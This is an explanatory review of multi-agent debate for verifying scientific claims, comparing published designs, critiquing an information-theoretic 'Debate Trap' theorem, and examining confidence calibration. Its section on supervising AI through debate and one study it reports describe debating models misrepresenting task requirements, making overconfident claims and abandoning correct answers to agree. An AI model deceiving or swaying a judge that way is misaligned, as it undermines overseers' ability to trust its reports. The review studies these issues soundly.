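In the simplest design, the agents are peers who revise their answers after reading one another's. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) uses three agents, which first answer alone and explain their reasoning. Each agent then reads all three responses and gives an updated answer. After two rounds of updates, the most common answer becomes the final one. If two agents had overlooked the younger patients, the third could point out the comparison and persuade them, but they could also talk the third out of the right answer.

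*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a system that assigns one debater to defend the claim and another to attack it, using the same evidence. After each exchange, a moderator summarises both cases and decides whether to continue. Once the arguments stop changing, the moderator writes a verdict with a justification. The attacker may question whether the evidence is sufficient, but neither debater argues for the verdict "not enough evidence", so it is up to the moderator to consider it.

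In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one debater searches an index of Wikipedia and the other searches the live web. Each writes a query, reads the top three documents and gives a verdict with reasons. In later rounds, each debater reads the other's last answer, can rewrite its query, and searches again. After every round, the system scores each answer on "faithfulness", the share of its statements that the documents support, and on how directly it addresses the claim. The debate ends early if the debaters agree and both answers score well enough. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds, with the whole exchange and the scores in its prompt.

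Shin's own design, Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), replaces argument with questions. One agent writes an initial explanation, and a second writes questions about its weak points. For drug A, a question might be "What happened to the younger patients?" A third agent checks those points against the evidence, and the system removes or qualifies whatever the evidence does not support.

In the detailed version, EGSR asks one question per round and retrieves five passages for it. It answers from those passages alone, without seeing the claim or the earlier reasoning, so the answer can't repeat them. It stops after three rounds, or sooner if two of three conditions hold: the passages seem sufficient, the verdict is stable, and the verdict has a clear lead in confidence. In 90% of cases it stopped after one round.

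### Sixteen designs on the same scientific claims

In May 2026, Shin compared 16 designs on 300 SciFact claims, using GPT-4o. The Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) estimates how well the evidence supports the statements in an explanation. The table shows eight of the designs, with the costs Shin reported.

| Design | Accuracy | SFS | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answer | 58.8% | 0.349 | 1.12 |
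| Retrieval, then one answer | 48.1% | 0.301 | 2.80 |
| SocraSynth, a five-round debate | 48.1% | 0.213 | 32.85 |
| DebateCV | 51.7% | 0.200 | 12.04 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 | 7.17 |
| EGSR | 48.2% | 0.343 | Not billed |
| Self-questioning without fresh evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 | 1.99 |
| UDPO, a one-sided debate | 16.5% | 0.207 | 7.25 |

Shin concludes that debate tends to preserve accuracy but makes the reasoning less grounded in the evidence, and that EGSR fixes this. DebateCV kept 88% of the zero-shot accuracy but lost 43% of the SFS, while EGSR kept 98% of the SFS but only 82% of the accuracy. Shin's summary makes it easy to miss that the zero-shot answer came first on both measures, ahead of all 15 other designs. Judging by these results alone, a single zero-shot answer is the best of these designs for getting a correct and well-supported verdict from GPT-4o.

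With 300 claims, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The 3.5-point gap between DebateCV and EGSR could therefore easily be due to chance, while the 10.6-point gap between EGSR and the zero-shot answer probably isn't.

The majority-vote debate was the most accurate of the debates, but it outputs only a verdict of about 30 characters, with no explanation for SFS to score. Its SFS of 0.006 therefore reflects the output format and doesn't show that debate ruined the reasoning. Attaching the explanation of an agent on the winning side would give SFS something to score.

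SocraSynth and DebateCV did produce explanations, so their low SFS scores of about 0.2 are more informative. SocraSynth's explanations also cited less of the evidence provided (50%) than zero-shot answers (62%) or EGSR (61%). Part of the drop in SFS may still come from its penalty on statements that combine several passages.

### What the comparison leaves open

Shin's appendix names the designs but leaves their prompts to separate files, so it is unclear what evidence each design had. Because the zero-shot answers cited 62% of the evidence provided, they probably had it in the prompt. EGSR had to retrieve passages from SciFact's abstracts. Its accuracy is almost identical to that of plain retrieval, so it may have lost accuracy because its search found worse evidence rather than because its questions did harm. If so, plain retrieval is the fairer comparison, and EGSR matches its accuracy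 with a higher SFS.

EGSR also has an advantage on SFS because its checker, like SFS, uses an entailment model to test answers against the evidence. The checker therefore filters out much of what SFS penalises.

Shin tests whether returning to the evidence matters by comparing EGSR with a self-questioning design that never does so. That design scored 0.308 on SFS, about three quarters of the way from the debates' 0.2 to EGSR's 0.343, so most of EGSR's advantage over debate on this measure could come from asking questions instead of arguing. Returning to the evidence made a larger difference to accuracy, which was 48.2% with it and 35.3% without it.

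Some of the results suggest errors in the experiment or its reporting. UDPO has an accuracy of 16.5%, and SSR, a design in which a model refines the weakest steps of its reasoning, has 21.1%. Both are far below random guessing, which could happen if a program failed to read many of the verdicts. UDPO's SFS is 0.207 in the table but near zero in a figure caption, and the text describes it as collapsing again, as it did for the majority vote. The reported 95% interval for the majority vote, −0.222 to −0.193, contains neither the drop in SFS (−0.343) nor the standardised effect size (−0.96).

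The costs are also implausibly high for dollars per claim, as Shin labels them. He et al. measured $0.0062 for a single GPT-4o answer and $0.0211 for DebateCV, while Shin's figures are 180 and 570 times higher. They make more sense as totals for all 300 claims, which would mean about $0.004 per claim for a single answer and $0.04 for DebateCV. Shin's cost chart places EGSR at about $0.05 per claim, next to $1.12 for a single answer. If the other costs are totals but EGSR's is per claim, EGSR costs over ten times as much as a single answer, not a twentieth as much.

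Shin repeated some of the designs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from 2024. The majority vote scored 0.011 on SFS and EGSR scored 0.331. Shin reports these as 3.2% and 95% of the baseline, but the percentages match a baseline of GPT-4o's zero-shot score, so they don't show how Claude's debates compare with its single answers.

A further run used 1,000 general claims from FEVER. The majority vote again scored close to zero, as any design that discards its explanations would. SocraSynth again had a lower SFS than the single answer, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 on SciFact. In the FEVER version of EGSR, the model wrote its own evidence instead of retrieving it. Shin acknowledges that this is closer to self-questioning and that the run doesn't reproduce EGSR's results from SciFact.

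### Two systems that beat a single answer

He et al. tested DebateCV on 500 general claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Two GPT-4o-mini debaters argued before a GPT-4o moderator, and the baselines used GPT-4o throughout. The table gives accuracy before any training.

| Method | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
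| One answer | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Three answers and a vote | 71.2% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Two cooperating agents | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| DebateCV | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

With the fact-checkers' evidence, debate scored 11.6 points higher than a single answer, and a simple vote scored 7.0 points higher. Two agents that cooperated instead of arguing came within 0.6 points of debate, a difference of three claims. Arguing therefore seems to have added little beyond having several agents work through the evidence.

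Debate helped in one example, where the claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. The single model answered "conflicting evidence" because some sources gave 27 October, the day she took office. The debaters argued for different readings of "confirmed", which led the moderator to notice that the sources described two events. Scientific claims can have the same problem, such as when two papers use "response" for different outcomes.

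Training made a much bigger difference than debate. With the fact-checkers' evidence, Llama 3.1 8B answering on its own got 61.4% right, and a version that other researchers had trained to give verdicts got 80.4%. A version that He and colleagues trained as a DebateCV moderator got 83.4%. Before training, debate had made this moderator too quick to answer "conflicting evidence". With retrieved evidence, it gave that answer in 26.2% of the cases where another label was right, about twice the single model's rate of 12.6%. After training, the rate was 1.5%.

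DebateCV thus raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.6 points in its developers' test and lowered it by 7.1 points in Shin's. The first test used general claims and the second used scientific ones, but the tests also differed in their evidence and labels. Shin also describes his version as a "conformity-vote variant", whereas in the original a moderator decides. The type of claim therefore may not explain the opposite results.

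Jeong and colleagues report larger gains for Tool-MAD, on 200 claims from each of four general datasets. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini:

| Design | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 47.0% |
| One agent searching Wikipedia | 44.0% |
| Debate without search | 52.9% |
| Debate with documents retrieved once | 68.0% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% |

Most of the improvement came with the documents. In a separate test, two debaters who shared one search tool averaged about 63%, so giving them different tools added about 8 points. Rewriting the queries between rounds, a central feature of the design, added nothing on one dataset and at most 2.5 points (five claims) on the others.

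Tool-MAD is not compared with a single model that reads the results of both searches. The single agent in the table searched only Wikipedia, and did worse than the model with no search. Live web search may also find the published fact-check of a claim, which would give the agent the answer. Tool-MAD's results therefore show that more varied evidence helps, but not how much the debate contributes.

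The medical tests come closest to scientific claims. Tool-MAD got 77% of the exam questions in MedQA right, compared with 74% for the debate that retrieved documents once. On PubMedQA, where the answer to each research question is "yes", "no" or "maybe", Tool-MAD got 29.0% right and the two other debates got 21.5% and 22.5%. All three did worse than random guessing, so their ranking is little evidence of which design is better.

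### The same budget spent on a vote

Three agents that answer once and then revise twice produce nine answers. With the same compute, one model could answer nine times independently, with the most common answer taken as the verdict, a method called self-consistency. It works because independent errors tend to cancel out. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three independent answers is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). In practice, a model tends to misread the same passage in the same way, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

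Shin leaves this baseline out because independent answers don't meet the conditions of the theorem behind the comparison. That is a good reason not to apply the theorem, but anyone choosing a design still needs to know how independent answers perform. Shin has pre-registered a pilot to test this.

Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. This comparison gives debate an advantage, because debate uses three times as many answers. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on the broad exam questions of MMLU, and in four on school mathematics. The accuracy of the group with three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than one percentage point on each test. The worst result was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group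 with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among four agents with a vote over 20 independent answers, using matched computing budgets, on mathematics, science and other exam questions. Debate averaged 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% for Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% against 58.2% for OLMo-3-7B. Most of debate's lead with Qwen comes from a single set of 60 moral questions, on which it scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. On the seven other sets, the average lead is only 0.8 points. With OLMo, debate did worse than the vote on four of the eight sets.

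For claim verification, the closest comparison is by He and colleagues, in which DebateCV beat the three-answer vote by 4.6 points with the fact-checkers' evidence and by 3.0 points with retrieved evidence. DebateCV was also cheaper, at $0.021 per claim compared with $0.028, because its debaters used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A vote among more GPT-4o-mini answers would be another sensible baseline.

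*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) included a stronger debater, GPT-5-mini. In one task, which resembles claim verification, the model reads passages retrieved from a legal contract and answers yes or no. A single GPT-5-mini got 83.4% right, and the best result for three debating copies was 80.6%. On multiple-choice exam questions, debate usually beat a single answer. The debaters could write at most five sentences per turn, which may have hurt them more on contracts than on exams. The single agent answered only once, so the gains on exams might have come from voting alone.

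### When debate can beat a vote

A vote fails when the right answer is in the minority. Zhao and colleagues use this to divide debate's effect into three parts. Let v be the share of questions on which a vote among the agents' first answers is right. Let h be the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and n the share on which no agent is right. Debate recovers a share r of the second group, finds the right answer for a share i of the third, and spoils a share d of the first. Its gain over the vote is then

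gain = h·r + n·i − v·d.

Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 claims, at least one agent is right on another 15, and no agent is right on the last 15. If debate corrects 40% of the second group and 10% of the third but spoils 5% of the first, the net gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 correct verdicts. If it spoils 12% of the first group instead, there is a net loss of 0.9. The more accurate the vote is, the smaller the share of its correct verdicts that debate can spoil before it lowers overall accuracy.

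For drug A, suppose three agents read only about the older patients and one makes the full comparison. A majority vote gives the wrong verdict, but debate could correct it if the three recognise that the full comparison settles the question. If all four read only about the older patients, one of them has to discover the missing figures during the debate. Using different models, or having the agents search for different evidence, could help in that case.

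Zhao and colleagues created variety among debaters by making small random changes to a model's weights and selecting four altered copies that complemented one another. In one test with Qwen3-4B and 300 questions, the copies' first vote was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one copy was right 84.0% of the time. After five rounds of debate, both figures were 76.3%. The debate improved the vote by 4 points, but afterwards no copy was right when the vote was wrong. A judge choosing among the final answers therefore could not have improved on the vote, but one that also saw the first-round answers could have chosen right answers that were lost during the debate.

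They also tested whether agents respond to the content of an argument or only to how many others disagree. They showed an agent correct and incorrect explanations of the same length, with the stated answers removed, and the correct ones shifted it further towards the right answer. In another test, three short messages in favour of the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but in an actual debate the messages may not favour the right answer.

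The agents' ability also matters. Debate improved little on the vote for Qwen2.5-3B but helped the newer Qwen3-4B. Wynn and colleagues likewise saw their largest losses in groups with a weak model. They found that agents often gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree instead of challenging mistakes. The prompt may encourage this by presenting the other responses as "additional advice" and requesting an updated answer.

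### What the agents are told to aim for

Asking agents to oppose each other is a way to prevent easy agreement, but it has its own cost. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analyse it as a game. Suppose that a judge has to decide whether an answer Y is 1 or 0 and starts with log-odds Λ₀. An ideal judge who reads messages m_A and m_B from the two debaters ends with

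Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B,

where l_A is the logarithm of how much more likely message m_A is if Y = 1 than if Y = 0, and l_B is the same for m_B. A debater whose only goal is to win may argue equally forcefully whether its side is right or wrong. Its message is then equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If both debaters do this, the judge learns nothing from the debate.

This is a worst case. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but they say an instruction to win doesn't guarantee this. A real judge can also end up worse off than before, because confident rhetoric may sway it.

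One study tested debate between two models on a task in which models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses, including its answers to fact-verification questions. Performance was measured with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. In four of six pairings, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. When told to reach agreement, they repeated each other, and a strong model often gave up a correct judgement to match a weaker partner. Yet the models tended to make different mistakes, so a judge who always sided with whichever model was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors.

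Chen and colleagues' alternative, ColMAD, prompts debaters to add any evidence the other has missed, concede sound points and look for weaknesses in their own case. A program checks that the debaters' quotations match the source exactly. ColMAD was the only one of the team's debate designs that beat the better single model on average, and the team reports that it also beat self-consistency with the same token budget. An exact quotation can still be one-sided, as the "older group only" explanation of drug A shows. The instruction to add missed evidence addresses that problem more directly than the quotation check, because even the agent defending the claim then has a reason to mention the younger patients.

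## The argument that debate without fresh evidence loses information

In Shin's tests with GPT-4o, the evidence supported explanations from debates less well than it supported single answers. Shin offers a theorem to explain this. If agents see the evidence only at the start and then read only one another's messages, those messages can't gain information about the evidence and will usually lose some. Shin calls the result the "Debate Trap" and extends the argument to single models that reason at length and to proposals for supervising advanced AI through debate. The central inequality is correct, but it covers fewer debates, and shows less about them, than Shin suggests.

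### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that a trial of drug A has four equally likely results: the drug works in both age groups, only in older patients, only in younger patients, or in neither. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the result, so someone who hasn't seen the trial faces 2 bits of uncertainty. In general, if the evidence E takes the value e with probability p(e), its entropy is

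H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e),

which here equals 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits.

The mutual information between E and a text O is the average amount by which reading O reduces that uncertainty:

I(E; O) = H(E) − H(E | O),

where H(E | O) is the uncertainty that remains. An explanation that names the result carries 2 bits. A yes-or-no vote on "the drug works in older patients" carries 1 bit, because it leaves two results equally likely. A vote on "the drug works in both groups" carries only 0.81 bits, because the likelier answer, "no", leaves three results open. No yes-or-no vote can carry more than 1 bit.

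The data processing inequality applies when information passes along a chain. If the writer of O¹ has read O⁰ but not E, then

I(E; O¹) ≤ I(E; O⁰).

Someone who hears only the vote can't work out which of the remaining results occurred, however long they think about it. The two sides can also be equal, because someone who copies a full explanation word for word loses no information.

### Shin's argument, premise by premise

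Let Oᵗ be everything the agents write in round t. Shin defines the "faithfulness" of that round as I(E; Oᵗ), which is yet another meaning of the word. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agents receive E once, before the debate starts.
2. What they write in round t + 1 depends only on Oᵗ and on the model.
3. The debate is therefore a chain, E → O⁰ → O¹ → … → Oᵀ, and I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ).
4. If the debate ends in a vote v among K labels, then I(E; v) ≤ H(v) ≤ log₂ K. With three labels, the vote carries at most 1.58 bits, however much the evidence contains.
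5. If each round instead adds material A drawn from the evidence and keeps all earlier text, then I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) = I(E; Oᵗ) + I(E; A | Oᵗ), which is at least I(E; Oᵗ).

The argument ends with Shin's case for EGSR, which questions an explanation and checks the answers against the evidence. Shin also requires that the agents share one model and that the system treat them symmetrically, but the inequality holds without either condition. Shin acknowledges that a debate between different models also can't add to the information in its first round.

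### Debates that repeat the evidence

The first two premises often fail in practice. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reproduces a typical debate prompt, which shows an agent the other agents' latest responses and its own, then repeats the question. In claim verification, the question would normally include the abstract, so an agent that had overlooked the younger patients could reread it. The debaters in Tool-MAD also search for new documents between rounds.

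Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't cover debates whose prompts repeat the evidence. We can't tell how many of his own debates it covers without seeing their prompts.

### Further objections

The following objections are original analysis, not points from a published critique.

The theorem rules out gains but doesn't show that losses occur. Shin claims that information must fall whenever a round can turn different inputs into the same output, as a summary does, but it falls only if this merging hides a difference in the evidence. For example, if two agents report the same trial result in different words and the next round keeps only one wording, different inputs lead to the same output, yet both bits of information survive.

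Debate can also spread information among agents without creating any. Suppose one agent reports only whether the drug works in older patients, and another reports only whether it works in younger patients. Each message carries 1 bit, and together they carry 2. After reading each other's messages, both agents can report the full result. The joint information is still 2 bits, as the theorem requires, but each agent's explanation now carries 2 bits instead of 1. A reader usually sees one explanation, so the information in it matters more than the joint total. The theorem doesn't limit how much one explanation carries, so it doesn't show that debate leaves a reader worse informed than a single answer would.

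Keeping the transcript also prevents losses, because a judge who reads every round still sees O⁰, and the available information stays at I(E; O⁰). The guarantee in step 5 depends on keeping all earlier text. EGSR removes or qualifies unsupported statements, so its final explanation may not meet that condition.

The theorem does not seem to apply to long reasoning by a single model. Shin argues that models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 compress the evidence further with every step they write. But such a model normally has access to the whole prompt as it generates each piece of text, so it can return to the evidence at any point.

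Carrying information about the evidence is also different from supporting a verdict. An explanation that copies the abstract keeps all of its information but gives no argument for the verdict. An explanation that predictably reverses every finding keeps just as much information, because a reader who knew the rule could recover the abstract, but the evidence contradicts every statement in the explanation. A good explanation leaves out most of the abstract, so it should lose some information.

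The limit of log₂ K bits applies to any bare verdict, whether it comes from a single model that outputs only "contradicted" or from three agents that vote. The limit therefore comes from the output format, not from debate.

### Why a second look at the same evidence can help

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a more careful version of the theorem, about the right answer Y instead of the evidence. Suppose that all agents share a text X, and that whatever else each one knows (X₁ to X_K) adds nothing about Y:

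I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X) = 0.

The debate transcript then adds no information about Y either, so an ideal reader with both the text and the transcript would be no more accurate than one with the text alone.

Language models are not ideal readers, and one can miss a comparison on a first reading but find it on a second. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that extra computation on the same text can improve a model's answers, and that debate is one way to use it. Experiments are needed to show whether debate uses it better than independent answers do. In *PACE*'s own test on difficult exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

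Debate could add information if the agents started with different evidence. In an extreme case, each of three agents knows one random bit, and the right answer is whether the number of ones is odd. The agents must pool all three bits to find the answer, because any two give no information about it. Real agents may still fail to combine their evidence. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the clues to a puzzle among agents, debate beat a vote that had a smaller budget but did worse than random guessing among the four options.

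### The theorem and the scores

Shin treats the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) as a practical stand-in for mutual information, but concedes that "SFS is not a direct estimator of I(E; Oᵗ)". The scores can therefore show whether support for explanations tends to decline during a debate, but they can't confirm or refute the theorem.

In SocraSynth, a five-round debate, GPT-4o's average SFS fell from 0.156 in round 1 to 0.125 in round 4, then rose to 0.131 in round 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 0.172 in round 1 to 0.133 in round 3. Shin describes the decline as monotonic, although GPT-4o's score rose in the last round. Mutual information cannot rise in a closed debate, so either this debate was not closed or SFS was measuring something other than mutual information.

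Most of the gap between debate and a single answer appeared in the first round, which scored 0.193 below the 0.349 of GPT-4o's single answers. Later rounds lowered the score by at most another 0.031. The theorem covers only changes after the first round, so it can't explain the larger drop. One possible cause is the instruction to argue for a side, which may lead debaters to make claims that go beyond the evidence. Shin's main results also give SocraSynth an SFS of 0.213, higher than any of the round scores he reports, so he may have scored a different text for those results, such as a closing summary.

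Shin's main evidence that the closed structure causes the information loss is a comparison between two questioning designs, one that returns to the evidence and one that doesn't. He also reports results for a debate with retrieval, which allows a rough comparison of formats.

| Design | SFS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SocraSynth debate | 0.213 | 48.1% |
| Debate with retrieval | 0.204 | 49.4% |
| Questioning without fresh evidence | 0.308 | 35.3% |
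| EGSR, which returns to the evidence | 0.343 | 48.2% |

Shin concludes from the last two rows that the closed structure is decisive, not the debate format. But most of EGSR's lead over debate on SFS came with the switch to questioning, and the debate with retrieval scored no higher than SocraSynth. However, that debate may have retrieved passages only once, at the start, in which case it was still closed.

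The two questioning designs differ in more than their access to evidence, since only EGSR has a separate checker. In an appendix, Shin attributes the 0.035 gap between them to EGSR framing the task as evaluation instead of conversation. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether information builds up over rounds, because EGSR usually stopped after one round. A cleaner test would run the same debate twice, showing the abstract in every round of one version and only at the start of the other.

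### Does debate raise belief in the right answer?

Choi and colleagues reached a related conclusion about accuracy. In their model, each agent keeps a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. The agent then adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it sees that answer, counting its own.

Suppose that five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. On average, three of their five answers will be right. Adding these answers to the starting weights gives an expected tally of 6 to 4, which is still 60%. The belief can change in a single debate, rising to 70% if four answers are right or falling to 50% if only two are. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. The result requires each agent's belief to match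 the average belief of the agents it hears from, and it assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments.

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, using two small language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that accuracy across both models averaged 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% after two rounds of debate, and 74.7% for a vote among the five first answers. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts.

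For Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote got 99% right and two rounds of debate got 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote led even without arithmetic, by 69.7% to 67.2% on the other six sets.

Shin presents this as a parallel to his theorem, but the results differ. In Choi and colleagues' model, belief in the right answer stays the same on average, while under Shin's inequality information can fall. Choi and colleagues' agents also reread the question in every round, so seeing the original material again was not enough to make debate beat the vote.

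For debate to improve accuracy on average, agents need some way to favour right answers over wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues made Qwen agents keep any correct answer they had given, average accuracy after five rounds of debate rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. In a practical version, agents kept an answer if it matched the majority. This raised accuracy to 75.2%, still below the 76.9% from the initial vote.

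Zhao and colleagues extend the tally by giving answers extra weight when agents check the arguments for them. Belief in the right answer then rises only if

W* / W > p,

where W is the total extra weight, W* is the part that goes to the right answer, and p is the belief in that answer without the checks. In the example above, p is 60%. If checking adds 3 to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one, the right answer gets 75% of the extra weight, and the expected tally becomes 9 to 5, or 64%. For scientific claims, an agent could make such checks by comparing each argument with the abstract. Access to the evidence would then help because it lets agents tell good arguments from bad ones, whether or not it adds any information.

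### Supervising AI through debate

A 2018 proposal uses debate to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which answer is right. Developers can then train the systems on the judge's decisions. Shin argues that safety cases for this approach assume that debate leads to honest reasoning, and that this assumption fails unless the debaters keep receiving outside evidence.

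*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judged debate from debate in which agents discuss a question and then vote. In judged debate, the debaters don't have to converge, because the judge decides. In some experiments, they can also quote from a passage that the judge can't see. The data processing inequality limits the judge to what the debaters pass on, but the judge starts with no information about the passage, gains some from every accurate quotation, and can end up knowing far more than before. Debaters who keep access to the passage can also quote new parts of it in each round, so Shin's first premise doesn't hold.

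Chen and colleagues formalise another advantage of opposed debaters. An ideal judge who sees only the points on which the debaters agree makes at least as many errors as one who sees all their messages, and makes more if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed the verdict. Debates that seek consensus risk losing information in this way, which is a reason to show the judge both sides.

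Experiments give this defence partial support. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges are less accurate when they hear a single advocate, assigned the wrong answer half the time, than when they hear two opposed debaters. With human advocates, many of the errors arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing an advocate to defend an answer it doesn't believe makes the single-advocate condition look weaker than it is. They also note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from revealing evidence the judge couldn't see.

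Their experiments used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed and defended a solution, and in the debate condition a critic agreed or disagreed with that solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and made no clear difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of accepting or summarising it. These gains fit Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's point about computation, since the problem already contained everything the judge needed. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

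Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and people without expertise chose between two statements before and after reading. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Accuracy after debate was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people.

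Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate than the human judges before the debate, so they had fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones.

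## Does confidence track accuracy, and when should a model abstain?

If a model is less confident when it is wrong, a team that screens thousands of claims can check the doubtful verdicts and accept the rest. To decide where to stop checking, the team also needs to know how often verdicts at each confidence level are right, for example those given with 80% confidence.

### Where confidence scores come from

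The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model how sure it is and have it write a number. Any model can do this, but the number is generated text, like the rest of the answer.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (piece of text) it might write next, so a program can read the probability of the word "contradicted" or average the token probabilities over a whole explanation. These probabilities also depend on wording. If the probability is split between "contradicted" and "refuted", each word gets a low probability even though the verdict is clear.

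Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same verdict. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but ten runs take ten times as much compute as one.

An entailment model's margin is the probability that the evidence entails a statement minus the probability that the evidence contradicts it. A margin near 1 or −1 indicates a clear relation between the two texts, but it doesn't show whether the system picked the right statements to compare.

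### Three measures on five verdicts

Suppose a model gives each verdict a confidence between 0 and 1. The squared error is (confidence − 1)² for a right verdict and confidence² for a wrong one.

| Claim | Confidence | Verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| C | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.64 |
| D | 0.7 | Right | 0.09 |
| E | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.25 |

Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy among verdicts of similar confidence. A, B and C have an average confidence of 0.87, and two of the three are right, a gap of 0.20. D and E have an average confidence of 0.60, and one of the two is right, a gap of 0.10. The model is overconfident in both groups. Weighting each gap by its number of verdicts gives a calibration error of (3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10) / 5 = 0.16.

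The Brier score is the average squared error, here 1.00 / 5 = 0.20. Lower is better.

AUROC measures discrimination. Pairing each of the three right verdicts with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is D against C), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model that gave all five verdicts a confidence of 0.6 would have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so nobody could use its confidence to pick out the doubtful verdicts. Halving every confidence in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83 and raise the Brier score to 0.25. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a high score doesn't show which of them is poor.

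### Confidence in Shin's 16 designs

Shin reports an average confidence for each of the 16 designs tested on SciFact with GPT-4o. The table shows seven of them.

| Design | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answer | 0.794 | 0.588 | 0.206 |
| Retrieval, then one answer | 0.753 | 0.481 | 0.272 |
| SocraSynth debate | 0.741 | 0.481 | 0.260 |
| DebateCV | 0.827 | 0.517 | 0.310 |
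| Debate ending in a majority vote | 0.859 | 0.536 | 0.323 |
| EGSR | 0.536 | 0.482 | 0.054 |
| UDPO, a one-sided debate | 0.734 | 0.165 | 0.569 |

All 16 designs were more confident than accurate. The gap was small for EGSR, the questioning design, because it was less confident than plain retrieval, not because it was more accurate. UDPO's gap may be partly due to the suspected errors in its accuracy figure.

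Across the 16 designs, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Leaving out the three designs with accuracy below 40% raises it to 0.44. With so few designs, both figures are compatible with no relationship, so average confidence is not a reliable guide to choosing the more accurate design.

We need confidence scores for individual claims, not just these averages, to know whether confidence separates right from wrong verdicts within a design. If GPT-4o's zero-shot answers had a confidence of 1.0 whenever they were right and 0.5 whenever they were wrong, the average would be 0.588 × 1.0 + 0.412 × 0.5 = 0.794, the reported figure. The AUROC would be 1, and a team could find every mistake. The average would also be 0.794 if every answer had that same confidence, but the AUROC would be 0.5.

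### What debate does to confidence

The two most confident designs, the majority-vote debate and DebateCV, were both less accurate than a single answer. The other debates were less confident than the single answer, so debate does not always raise confidence. In Shin's versions, the two most confident designs both relied on a vote. When agents have read one another's answers, a vote among them can make a verdict look better supported than it is.

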